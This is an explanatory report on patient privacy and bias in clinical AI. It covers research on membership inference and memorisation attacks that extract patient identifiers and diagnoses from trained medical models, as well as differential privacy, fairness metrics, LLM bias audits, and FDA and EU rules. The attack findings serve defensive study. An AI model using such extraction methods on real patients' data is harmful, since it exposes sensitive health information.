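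Some common practices carry a much higher risk. Companies that combine records from several hospitals often replace each name with a scrambled code, called a token, so that developers can link a person's records without seeing who the person is. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* compares six kinds of token on 25 million people from the voter lists of Florida, North Carolina and Ohio, with sex, birth year and the first three digits of the ZIP code left visible. One kind exposed 45% of people. The other five each exposed fewer than 2%, and one of those exposed nobody.

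### What a trained model can give away

A trained model's internal settings may retain traces of its training records, even though it doesn't keep the records in a file. One kind of leak reveals membership, meaning that a particular person was in the training data. Models tend to make slightly more confident predictions about records they were trained on, so an attacker who has someone's record can check for that extra confidence. If a model was trained only on people with HIV, membership reveals the diagnosis. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes a version of this attack that detects whether a whole group of patients, such as a small study or one hospital's cases, was in the training data. Logistic regression, a simple, transparent method used in many clinical scores, is particularly vulnerable to membership attacks.

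Researchers disagree about how much membership attacks matter. They usually score an attack by how many training patients it identifies at a very low false-positive rate, according to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025). *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a disclosure is a real threat only if it is unequivocal, and that attacks rarely achieve this against models that generalise well. On that view, developers who rely on these attacks to measure risk may give up accuracy for little benefit. The argument is reasonable for a model that outputs only a single risk score, but generative models can also reproduce parts of a record, which is a more direct leak.

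Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained a language model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to suggest diagnoses, which raised its accuracy from 48.6% to 54.8%. When prompted with the opening of each record, the model reproduced 3,192 identifiers (2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations). It copied more when the prompt included more of the record. Copying rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy improved until the seventh, so stopping the training early would have reduced the copying but left the model less accurate.

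The result is less alarming than the count suggests, because the attacker needed part of the record to begin with and Li and colleagues had not de-identified the notes. They argue that de-identification might not have been enough, since their detection program missed 30 identifiers in 200 outputs they checked by hand. But 23 of the 30 were the patient's sex, which is not on HIPAA's list of identifiers. Their stronger evidence is that the same outputs contained 98 other sensitive items, such as histories of substance use and details about relatives, which a program that looks for names and dates would leave in place.

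Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what an attacker can get from a trained model without having any of the patient's record. They trained a model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 192 small family practices in the United States, choosing only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis to approximate the worst case. They then varied what the attacker knew.

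The attacker did no better than chance with only facts such as age, sex, occupation and marital status, and adding a name and a partial list of medicines helped little. The attack worked much better with the details on an appointment reminder: name, date of birth, date of the last visit, doctor and practice. With these, the model copied text from the patient's own notes in 95.9% of its outputs, and the AUROC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Ronaghi and colleagues compared these patients with similar ones whose notes the model had never processed, and the difference showed that most of the gain came from memorization rather than good guessing. If the sepsis patient's notes had gone into such a model under her own name, a relative who found her appointment letter would have the details needed for this attack.

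The AUROC covers only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which were about a third of the outputs for abortion and HIV. Of the copied text, 36% was boilerplate, such as lists of normal findings, which reveals nothing about any patient. The researchers used neither de-identification nor the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and either might reduce the leak.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found far less memorisation in a different kind of model. They used coded events (diagnoses, drugs, test results) for 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. They gave the model just enough of each patient's history to be unique and let it continue the history. Among people who had depression, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of continuations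 for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it.

The researchers also trained a second copy of the model with a random label, A or B, attached to each patient. Medical knowledge could not help predict the label, so the model could succeed only by memorising patients. The AUROC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others, which indicates weak but real memorisation. When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, it recovered practically every label, which confirms that the test can detect memorisation.

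The size of the model relative to its data probably explains part of the difference. Ronaghi and colleagues adapted a model with about nine billion parameters to a billion word fragments of notes, while Stibbe and colleagues fitted about 50 million parameters to 290 million coded events. Free text also contains more details unique to one person, including names.

### Which patients are most exposed

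Averages hide the patients at greatest risk. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) also trained a model on MIMIC-IV and looked separately at people with a diagnosis or procedure that occurs only once in the data. A code that rare identifies a person almost as well as a name does. They also single out patients over 85, about 5% of the collection, because a model has fewer similar people to learn from and an attacker has fewer to choose between.

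It is often hard to tell whether a model has memorised a patient or made a sound inference. In one test by Tonekaboni and colleagues, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of certain immune cells, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations when given little more than a 48-year-old's history of falls. The researchers propose changing details such as age and running the model again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model has probably memorised the person. In the two cases they illustrate, the prediction stayed much the same at nearby ages.

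People with long records face a further risk because clinicians often copy text from one note to the next. In the family-practice study, 37.5% of the memorised passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues also point out that de-identification programs work less well for some demographic groups, which leaves more identifying detail in those patients' notes.

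### When a model counts as anonymous

In the EU, a model that still contains personal data is itself subject to the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities can't treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Both tests take account of all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

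The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. The results of Stibbe and colleagues would support a claim of anonymity but not prove it, because a model that is safe for nearly everyone might still expose a few unusual patients. The model of Ronaghi and colleagues would almost certainly fail. An authority may expect less testing of a model that only a hospital's own staff can use than of one on the open internet.

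The EDPB lists evidence that a developer could show, though no item is compulsory or decisive:

- how it selected its sources, and whether it removed or coded personal data before training;
- whether it used methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy;
- the ratio of training data to the number of model settings;
- audits of the design, and reports on who tested the model, when and how;
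- results of attacks on the model, including membership inference and attempts to make it reproduce training data.

Passing such tests proves resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. If the authority finds the documents unconvincing, it can conclude that the developer has breached the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance.

A hospital that buys a model has reason to ask for this evidence. If the model is not anonymous, the hospital may be processing the training patients' data whenever it runs the model, and the EDPB expects it to have checked that the developer obtained those data lawfully. The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, even if the original training was unlawful. The same test should help the European Health Data Space's access bodies decide whether a trained model may leave the secure environment.

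### Federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' records and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages these changes to update the model, then sends out the new version for another round. This suits hospitals that can't lawfully or practically send records to one another.

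In federated learning, each hospital calculates its updates directly from its records, so someone who intercepts an update or runs the server may be able to infer details about patients. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) describes two remedies that projects often combine. Hospitals can add noise to their updates, or use cryptography to compute a joint result without revealing their separate contributions. Cryptography protects the updates in transit but does not stop the finished model from memorising a patient. Federated learning avoids moving records, but the leaks that Li and Ronaghi measured could still occur in a federated model.

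### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from a result, whatever else they know. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ by a single record, and a training procedure M that includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget, and smaller values protect more. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for failure. Leaving delta aside, including one record at epsilon = 1 makes any result at most about 2.72 times as likely. Suppose the hospital leaves the sepsis patient out of the training data, and an attacker wrongly concludes 1% of the time that she was in it. If the hospital includes her, the attacker can reach that conclusion at most about 2.72% of the time. The factor is about 20 at epsilon = 3 and about 8,100 at epsilon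 = 9, where the formal guarantee means little, though the noise still makes known attacks harder.

To train a model this way, developers calculate how each record would change the model's settings, cap the size of each change, average the capped changes, add random noise and update the model. They repeat this many times and keep a running total of the privacy budget used. The cap and the noise reduce the model's accuracy.

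Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured how much performance is lost to privacy protection, using 591,884 chest X-rays from five data sets in four countries. Their models detected five findings. Some started from a model trained on ordinary photographs and others from one trained on a separate set of chest X-rays, with or without differential privacy in that first stage. The table gives the average AUROC over the five data sets.

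| Epsilon (upper limit) | Started from photographs | Started from X-rays, first stage unprotected | Started from X-rays, first stage protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| 9 | 0.726 | 0.830 | 0.779 |
| 6 | 0.720 | 0.828 | 0.779 |
| 3 | 0.701 | 0.826 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.668 | 0.821 | 0.772 |

Most of the performance loss occurs between no privacy and epsilon = 9. A much stricter budget reduces performance only a little more, at least for models pretrained on X-rays. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller set of measurements, where a model pretrained on chest X-rays fell from 0.900 to 0.858 at epsilon = 8.2 and to 0.839 at 0.7. A developer who accepts the loss from weak protection might therefore consider strong protection. However, in the best column, patients whose X-rays were used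 in the unprotected first stage of training get no privacy guarantee.

The guarantee also applies to each X-ray, not each patient. For someone with five X-rays in the data, it weakens to five times epsilon, so at epsilon = 1 the factor rises from 2.72 to about 148. Clinical notes that repeat the same facts over many visits would have the same problem unless the developer counted all of a patient's notes as one record.

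The noise added to protect privacy affects small groups more. If a hospital publishes a count of missed sepsis cases with epsilon = 1, it adds noise that averages about one case in either direction. That hardly matters for a count of 50, but it can make a count of three useless. Similarly, a rare group's contribution to training is easily lost in the noise. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found the largest drop in performance in their smallest data set, which had 12,000 training images. There, models first trained on photographs fell from 0.885 to 0.594 at epsilon = 1, compared with drops of 0.13 to 0.17 in the four larger sets. Starting with X-rays instead cut the drop in the small set to 0.038. It also gave the best results under privacy for the worst-performing group by age and sex.

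Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies and concluded that privacy protection reduces performance unevenly across demographic groups, to a degree that depends on the task and the data. Most of the studies did not report results by group. A hospital that adopts a private model should therefore ask for these results, because an acceptable average could hide a serious loss for a minority of its patients.

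### What regulators ask developers to test

No regulator in the EU or the United States has set a limit on how much patient data a clinical model may leak. The EDPB's list of tests applies when a developer claims that its model is anonymous, so a developer that treats its model as personal data can avoid them but must meet the GDPR's other duties. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices, they will also require measures against attacks on confidentiality, where appropriate to the risks.

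HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify a data set, and neither requires testing models trained on it. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data leakage and reconstructing information from models among the security threats that makers should consider. Ontario has one of the few official numerical thresholds for re-identification risk, though it applies to releasing data, not models. According to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026), the province's privacy commissioner has used 0.09, roughly a one-in-eleven chance of picking out the right person.

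## How is bias in a clinical AI measured?

Testers look for bias through subgroup analysis, which means reporting performance separately for groups of patients, such as by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital. An overall figure can hide gaps between these groups. If a sepsis score catches 90% of the cases on a ward, and four-fifths of those cases are white patients, it might be catching 95% of theirs and only 70% of everyone else's. Many testers skip this analysis. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review of 84 studies of surgical decision support, of which only 5 reported any analysis of equity. According to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, none of four real-world studies of AI triage compared its accuracy or safety across social groups, although two had collected the data to do so.

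### Where bias comes from

One cause of bias is training data that do not resemble the patients the software will be used on. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* describes an MRI model that did worse on scanners from makers other than GE, and a kidney study that drew all its patients from hospitals in Wuhan. Testing on more patients from the same hospital won't reveal this weakness, because the test set leaves out the same people and machines as the training set.

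Developers can also choose the wrong target, the quantity the model learns to predict. The best-known case concerns software that US health systems use to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one such program at an academic medical centre. The program ranked patients by their predicted health care costs. Patients in the 97th percentile and above automatically qualified for the extra help, and those from the 55th to the 96th could receive it depending on their doctor's input, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

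Cost was a poor stand-in for need because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, who have better access to care. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that, among patients the program classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reported that the bias fell by 84% when the researchers changed the model to include the number of chronic illnesses a patient was likely to have in the next year.

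These numbers come from one program at one centre, but testers elsewhere could miss bias in the same way. Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs, so a subgroup analysis that compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with the patients' illnesses. Expert labels can hide the same problem if the experts underdiagnose one group.

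A third cause is a shortcut, a feature that occurs with the disease in the training data but has no clinical connection to it. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model can learn to recognise the machine's images instead of the disease. It will then do badly on a ward where everyone gets the portable machine. Ordinary records also contain shortcuts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These mostly indicate how often someone uses health care, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

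### Four ways to compare groups

Fairness has several competing definitions, and four of them matter most in medicine:

- Equal sensitivity: the software catches the same share of sick patients in each group.
- Equal specificity: it clears the same share of well patients in each group.
- Equal predictive value: a positive result is right equally often in each group.
- Equal calibration: a given score means the same risk in each group, so that among patients scored at 20%, about 20% have the disease whichever group they belong to.

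For example, software might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups, one where 10% of patients have the disease and one where 30% do.

| | 10% have the disease | 30% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 270 of 300 |
| Well patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 70 of 700 |
| Positive results that are right | 90 of 180 (50%) | 270 of 340 (79%) |
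| Negative results that are wrong | 10 of 820 (1.2%) | 30 of 660 (4.5%) |

The software meets the first two definitions exactly, yet a positive result is correct about 50% of the time in one group and 79% in the other. The difference comes entirely from the disease rates. To bring the second group's predictive value down to 50% without missing more cases, the software would have to raise 270 false alarms among its 700 well patients, a rate of 39% instead of 10%. Raising the first group's predictive value to 79% would require cutting its false alarms from 90 to about 23, and specificity would then differ between the groups. If disease rates differ and the software raises any false alarms, then sensitivity, specificity and predictive value cannot all be equal across the groups.

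Calibration runs into the same conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for risk scores, and the core of the argument is short. Suppose a score is well calibrated in two groups, so that each group's average score equals its disease rate, p. Suppose also that sick patients have the same average score, a, in both groups, and that well patients have the same average score, b. Then in each group

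p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, or, rearranged, p × (1 − a + b) = b

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so if p differs between them, the equation can hold for both only if 1 − a + b is zero. Then b = 0 and a = 1, which means the score must be perfect, giving every sick patient 100% and every well patient 0%.

So a hospital has to choose between these measures based on what it does with the output. If an alarm brings a nurse to the bedside, the main harm is a missed case, so sensitivity matters most. If a score decides who gets one of a few places on a programme, calibration matters most, because patients with equal scores compete for the same place. The cost-based program failed on calibration when researchers measured it against illness.

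A useful report on bias gives each group's figures as well as the gap between them, because software can equalise sensitivity by missing more cases in the group it served better.

### How many patients a comparison needs

If software finds 27 of 30 cases among a hospital's Black patients and 270 of 300 among its white patients, its measured sensitivity is 90% in both groups. But the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the result) is about 74% to 97% for the Black patients and 86% to 93% for the white patients. The true sensitivities could be 75% and 92%, so the hospital can't conclude from these results that the software works equally well for both groups.

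The ward in the earlier example had only about three sepsis cases from one ethnic group among its 1,000 patients. Collecting 30 cases from that group would take about 10,000 patients, and collecting 300 would take 100,000.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and gave the tool 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, among other details. It recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of the Black patients and 14.3% of the white ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with anything from a gap of about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to one of 14 points against them. In one diabetic emergency, the tool underestimated the urgency in 4 of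 8 answers about Black patients and 1 of 8 about white patients, a difference that could easily be chance. A finding of "no significant bias" from a test this size is very little evidence about whether the tool is fair.

### Corrections that did not carry to other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether developers can remove bias during training and whether the improvement lasts when another hospital uses the model. They trained 3,456 models on a collection of chest X-rays from Boston. Each model was trained to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. They measured the errors most likely to delay care (missed disease, or a wrong "no finding") by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined, then tested the models on five other collections from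 the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

Ordinary training produced error gaps of up to 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Earlier research had shown that models can infer a patient's race, sex and age from an X-ray far better than radiologists can, so Yang and colleagues checked whether the models were using these traits as shortcuts. They froze each model's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's traits from them. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the error gaps tended to be, with correlations of up to 0.82. This suggests but doesn't prove that the models used the traits as shortcuts, because a model can carry information about race without using it.

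The researchers then tried to correct the models, either by giving more weight to under-represented groups or by training the model to remove demographic information from its features. These corrections worked well on the Boston data. For enlarged hearts, ordinary models had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100, and the best corrected models closed it with a similar AUROC. But among models predicting "no finding", those with smaller error gaps between groups tended to have larger calibration gaps, as the mathematics would suggest.

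The corrections were unreliable on the other collections. Overall accuracy in Boston predicted accuracy on those collections well, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness less reliably. Yang and colleagues compared 16 combinations of finding and patient trait. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. One model trained on Stanford X-rays had almost no gap between men and women at Stanford. On the Boston X-rays, its rate of wrongly declaring sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

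Developers can improve the odds that a model will be fair on outside data by choosing one whose features reveal the least about patients' traits. On average, such models were fairer on outside data than the models with the smallest gap on the original data. The evidence is thinner for race than for age and sex, because only the Boston and Stanford collections record race. Still, a hospital that buys imaging software can't rely on the developer's fairness figures and has to measure the gaps on its own patients.

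### Testing medical language models

When there are too few patients to test a language model on, testers can use invented cases. They take a written case, change only the patient's race, sex or other label, and compare the answers. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues) tested nine models this way on 1,000 emergency cases in 32 variations, and found that the recommendations changed with the label. A follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-5 on 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had done so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups.

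*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied a similar test to OpenEvidence, a tool that uses the medical literature to answer doctors' questions. Its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across sociodemographic labels, but its advice on mental-health screening varied sharply. Written rules cover the first three decisions more fully, which may be why the label had less effect on them.

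The largest recent test for bias in pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), found none. It tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, gpt-oss 120B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3 235B, and ran some of them at several settings. The models assessed 56 written cases in which the patient was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, and male or female. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others implied them through a name such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker, in case an explicit label made the models unusually careful.

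Young and Matthews paired each answer with the same model's answer about a white man with the same condition. They also measured how often a model changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a tester who ignores this can mistake random variation for bias. In earlier work that Young and Matthews cite, a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeat runs, and in 17.9% where the decision concerned controlled drugs.

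None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the models' pain ratings differed between groups by less than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, because the first of the two studies could not rule out differences between groups of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. The same white male patients were offered the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and settings. Most of the commercial models were small, cheap versions, so the result may not hold for each company's strongest model.

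A study that makes many comparisons needs to correct for their number, because some differences can look significant by chance. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases and concluded that the models were biased. Ten of its 216 comparisons between races were significant at the usual 5% level, but it made no correction, and chance alone would produce about eleven.

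Very large tests can also mislead by making trivial differences statistically significant. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's outlook better than men's by a statistically significant 0.043 points on a five-point scale.

Changing a patient's group label shows whether the model's answer changes, but not which answer is right. More depression screening for a group may be justified if its members have higher rates of depression, but screening all of them regardless of their complaint is hard to defend. The method also misses bias that doesn't depend on the label. Real patients from different groups may describe symptoms differently or have less complete records, and only a subgroup analysis of real patients would show how well the model performs for each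 group.

### Should a model use race as an input?

Many clinical formulas have explicitly used race as an input. The standard US equation for kidney function multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. A blood result that gave anyone else a score of 18 gave a Black patient about 21, which was too high to join the transplant waiting list because the cut-off was 20. The equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function and delayed their access to transplants. Kidney specialists dropped the adjustment in 2021.

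The best argument for keeping race in a model is calibration, meaning that predicted risks match actual rates in each group. Suppose two groups look identical in the medical record, but one has a 10% risk of heart disease and the other 6%, because of poverty or pollution that nobody recorded. If a quarter of the patients belong to the first group, a model without race predicts a 7% risk for everyone. A clinic that offers treatment at 8% would then treat nobody, including the higher-risk quarter. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes groups that warn, for this reason, that removing a strong predictor could widen disparities.

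Opponents reply that race is a social category, a proxy for causes that researchers should measure directly, and that medical records also reflect unequal care. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, adding race to a model of emergency patients lowered its sensitivity for Black and Hispanic patients. The model predicted whether doctors had admitted each patient, not whether the patient needed admission. If doctors had admitted Black patients less readily than equally sick white patients, race would have helped the model reproduce that disparity.

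Leaving race out of a model's inputs does not make the model neutral. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was biased even though it did not use race, and an imaging model can infer a patient's race from an X-ray.

Whether a model should include race depends largely on what it predicts. Including race can correct an underestimate of risk when the model predicts an outcome that hospitals record about equally well for everyone, such as death, but it is more likely to reproduce past neglect when the model predicts a cost or a doctor's past decision. Sometimes a better measurement removes the need to choose, as when laboratories estimate kidney function partly from cystatin C, a blood marker that depends much less on race.

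Bias is harder to judge in lung function tests. In 2023 the American and European professional societies endorsed equations that average across racial groups, which should help doctors recognise lung disease earlier in Black patients. But the lower readings these equations give Black patients can also rule them out of an operation or a job that demands healthy lungs, so the same change may help or harm a patient depending on how the reading is used.

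## What must developers and hospitals do about bias?

Developers choose the training data and see the first test results, and hospitals decide which patients the software will score and what staff do when an alarm sounds. In the United States, developers so far face non-binding recommendations, but hospitals already have a binding, if vague, duty. In the EU, developers face a law whose duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

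### Developers in the United States

The FDA considers how a device performs in different groups of patients when judging whether it is safe and effective. The details are in the FDA's guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft.

The FDA first recommends that a developer show that the patients in its data resemble the intended patients. The comparison covers age, sex, race, ethnicity, height, weight, the severity and subtype of the disease, other illnesses, and the equipment that produced the data. For a sepsis score, the developer would have to consider whether the training hospitals had as many mild cases and as many patients on dialysis as the hospitals that will buy it.

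The people who build the model should not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. Developers may clean their training data by dropping incomplete records, but the FDA wants them to process test data only as the finished product would. Dropping incomplete test records can hide bias. For example, doctors use a blood test for lactate to judge sepsis. If staff order it less often for some groups, dropping records without a lactate result removes more of their patients from the test data and makes the model look better than it is.

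The FDA considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". That is a low bar, because university hospitals in Boston, Chicago and San Francisco would meet it with hardly any rural patients, though the FDA also mentions mixing large academic hospitals with community ones. In chest X-ray experiments by Yang and colleagues, models that were fair at one hospital often weren't fair at others, which suggests that testing at even three well-chosen sites can't show that a model will be fair at a fourth. Developers who test on foreign patients should explain how those patients and their care compare with those in the United States, and may need a larger share of American data than makers of other devices.

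The developer should then report performance separately for each of these characteristics. The FDA warns that poor results in a subgroup could make the device unsafe for that group and narrow its intended use. Narrowing works well enough for age, since a maker can label its software for adults only, but a hospital could hardly use a sepsis score only on its white patients. If performance differs between racial groups, the maker's realistic options are to retrain the model, change the alarm threshold or disclose the problem.

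If a characteristic is missing from the data, the developer should explain why and justify using the data without it. The FDA accepts that some information will not be available. This is sensible, since many older records don't include the patient's ethnicity, but it means that a developer can file an application with no results by ethnicity if the reviewer finds the reasons good enough.

#### What has changed since January 2025

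The FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump returned to office and ordered federal agencies to remove material on diversity, equity and inclusion. By 24 January the agency had taken down two other draft guidances, one on sex- and gender-specific data and one on diversity action plans, according to Arnold & Porter (2025). A diversity action plan sets out how a clinical study's sponsor will enrol patients from different groups. After a court ordered the government to restore deleted health pages, the FDA restored the guidance on diversity action plans on 12 February, together with a draft on collecting race and ethnicity data, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order*.

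In 2022 Congress required diversity action plans for certain studies, but the requirement takes effect only after the FDA publishes final guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*. The FDA missed its 26 June 2025 deadline for publishing that guidance. The lack of this requirement matters less for AI than for implants or drugs, because developers mostly test AI on stored records without enrolling participants.

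The agency has also rewritten guidance that was already in force. In March 2025 it reissued its 2014 advice on sex-specific data in device studies. The old text had a section encouraging makers to consider age, race and ethnicity as well as sex. The new one drops that section, mentions race only in footnotes and removes the word "diverse" from "diverse populations", according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA reissues sex-specific data guidance after sanitizing anything considered DEI-related*. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references*, reports that the FDA reissued a separate draft on sex differences in January 2026 without its references to gender. The draft still encourages sponsors to enrol enough women and to plan trials that can assess benefits and risks for each sex.

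The FDA still wants results by sex, but has retreated on race and ethnicity in its general advice to device makers. The AI draft, which names both, has not changed. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, the head of the device centre, said that makers must train AI on data reflecting the intended patients and should validate it in them, MedTech Dive reported. That principle can be stated without mentioning race, so the FDA could keep it in the final version and drop race and ethnicity from the list of characteristics. A maker that wants to be safe under either version would still report results by race and ethnicity.

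### Developers in the European Union

Article 10 of the AI Act makes much of this advice law for high-risk systems, which include most medical AI. Developers must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. For example, a developer with a score built on Finnish intensive care records would need more data before offering it to emergency departments in Portugal.

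The European Commission's *Article 10* page lists the steps developers must take. They must write down what they assume the data measure, assess whether they have enough suitable data, look for gaps and decide how to fill them. They must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Writing down assumptions would have helped the makers of the cost-based program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because they would have had to state that they were using cost to measure medical need.

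The law specifically addresses systems whose outputs affect their own later inputs. A sepsis score can do this because doctors order more tests for patients it flags, and so record more sepsis in those patients. If the score tends to miss South Asian patients, fewer of their cases enter the records, and a model retrained on those records will give them even lower risk scores.

Developers who build systems without training a model have these duties only for their testing data, according to *Article 10 Data and data governance*. The Act does not require makers of medical devices to test for bias until these duties start in August 2028.

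Device law already partly addresses bias, because a maker's clinical evidence has to fit the product's intended patients. A notified body reviewing a sepsis score "for adults" can ask for evidence in people over 80. But the Medical Device Regulation doesn't list groups for which every maker must report results. Article 10 of the AI Act adds most to device law in its rules on choosing training data.

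#### The missing standard

Makers do not yet have a technical standard for complying with Article 10, but the European standards bodies are drafting two. The first, prEN 18283, will cover bias in the data and bias from design choices in the algorithm, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. The second, prEN 18284, will define ways to measure qualities of data sets, such as representativeness (StandICT.eu, *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*). Both were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office.

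In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work by having a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The aim is to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Publication alone will not settle a maker's legal position, because the Commission must review each standard against the Act before listing it in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

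In the meantime, makers can use ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 international specification on treating unwanted bias. It is voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance in the EU.

The standards may also leave the hardest decisions to the developer. According to its summary, the bias standard will include bias that developers and deployers do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Under that wording, a developer that never specified equal performance for older patients might not have to treat a gap as bias. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of the European standards bodies in the AI Act, raises wider doubts about whether this work is feasible, legitimate and compatible with fundamental rights. These doubts have some merit, because how large a gap in missed diagnoses patients should have to accept is a political question, even if engineers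 can agree on how to calculate the gap.

### Hospitals in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Almost every hospital receives this money through Medicare or Medicaid, and many insurers receive it too. HHS published a new rule under Section 1557 in the Federal Register (2024) that includes a provision on decision tools (45 CFR 92.210).

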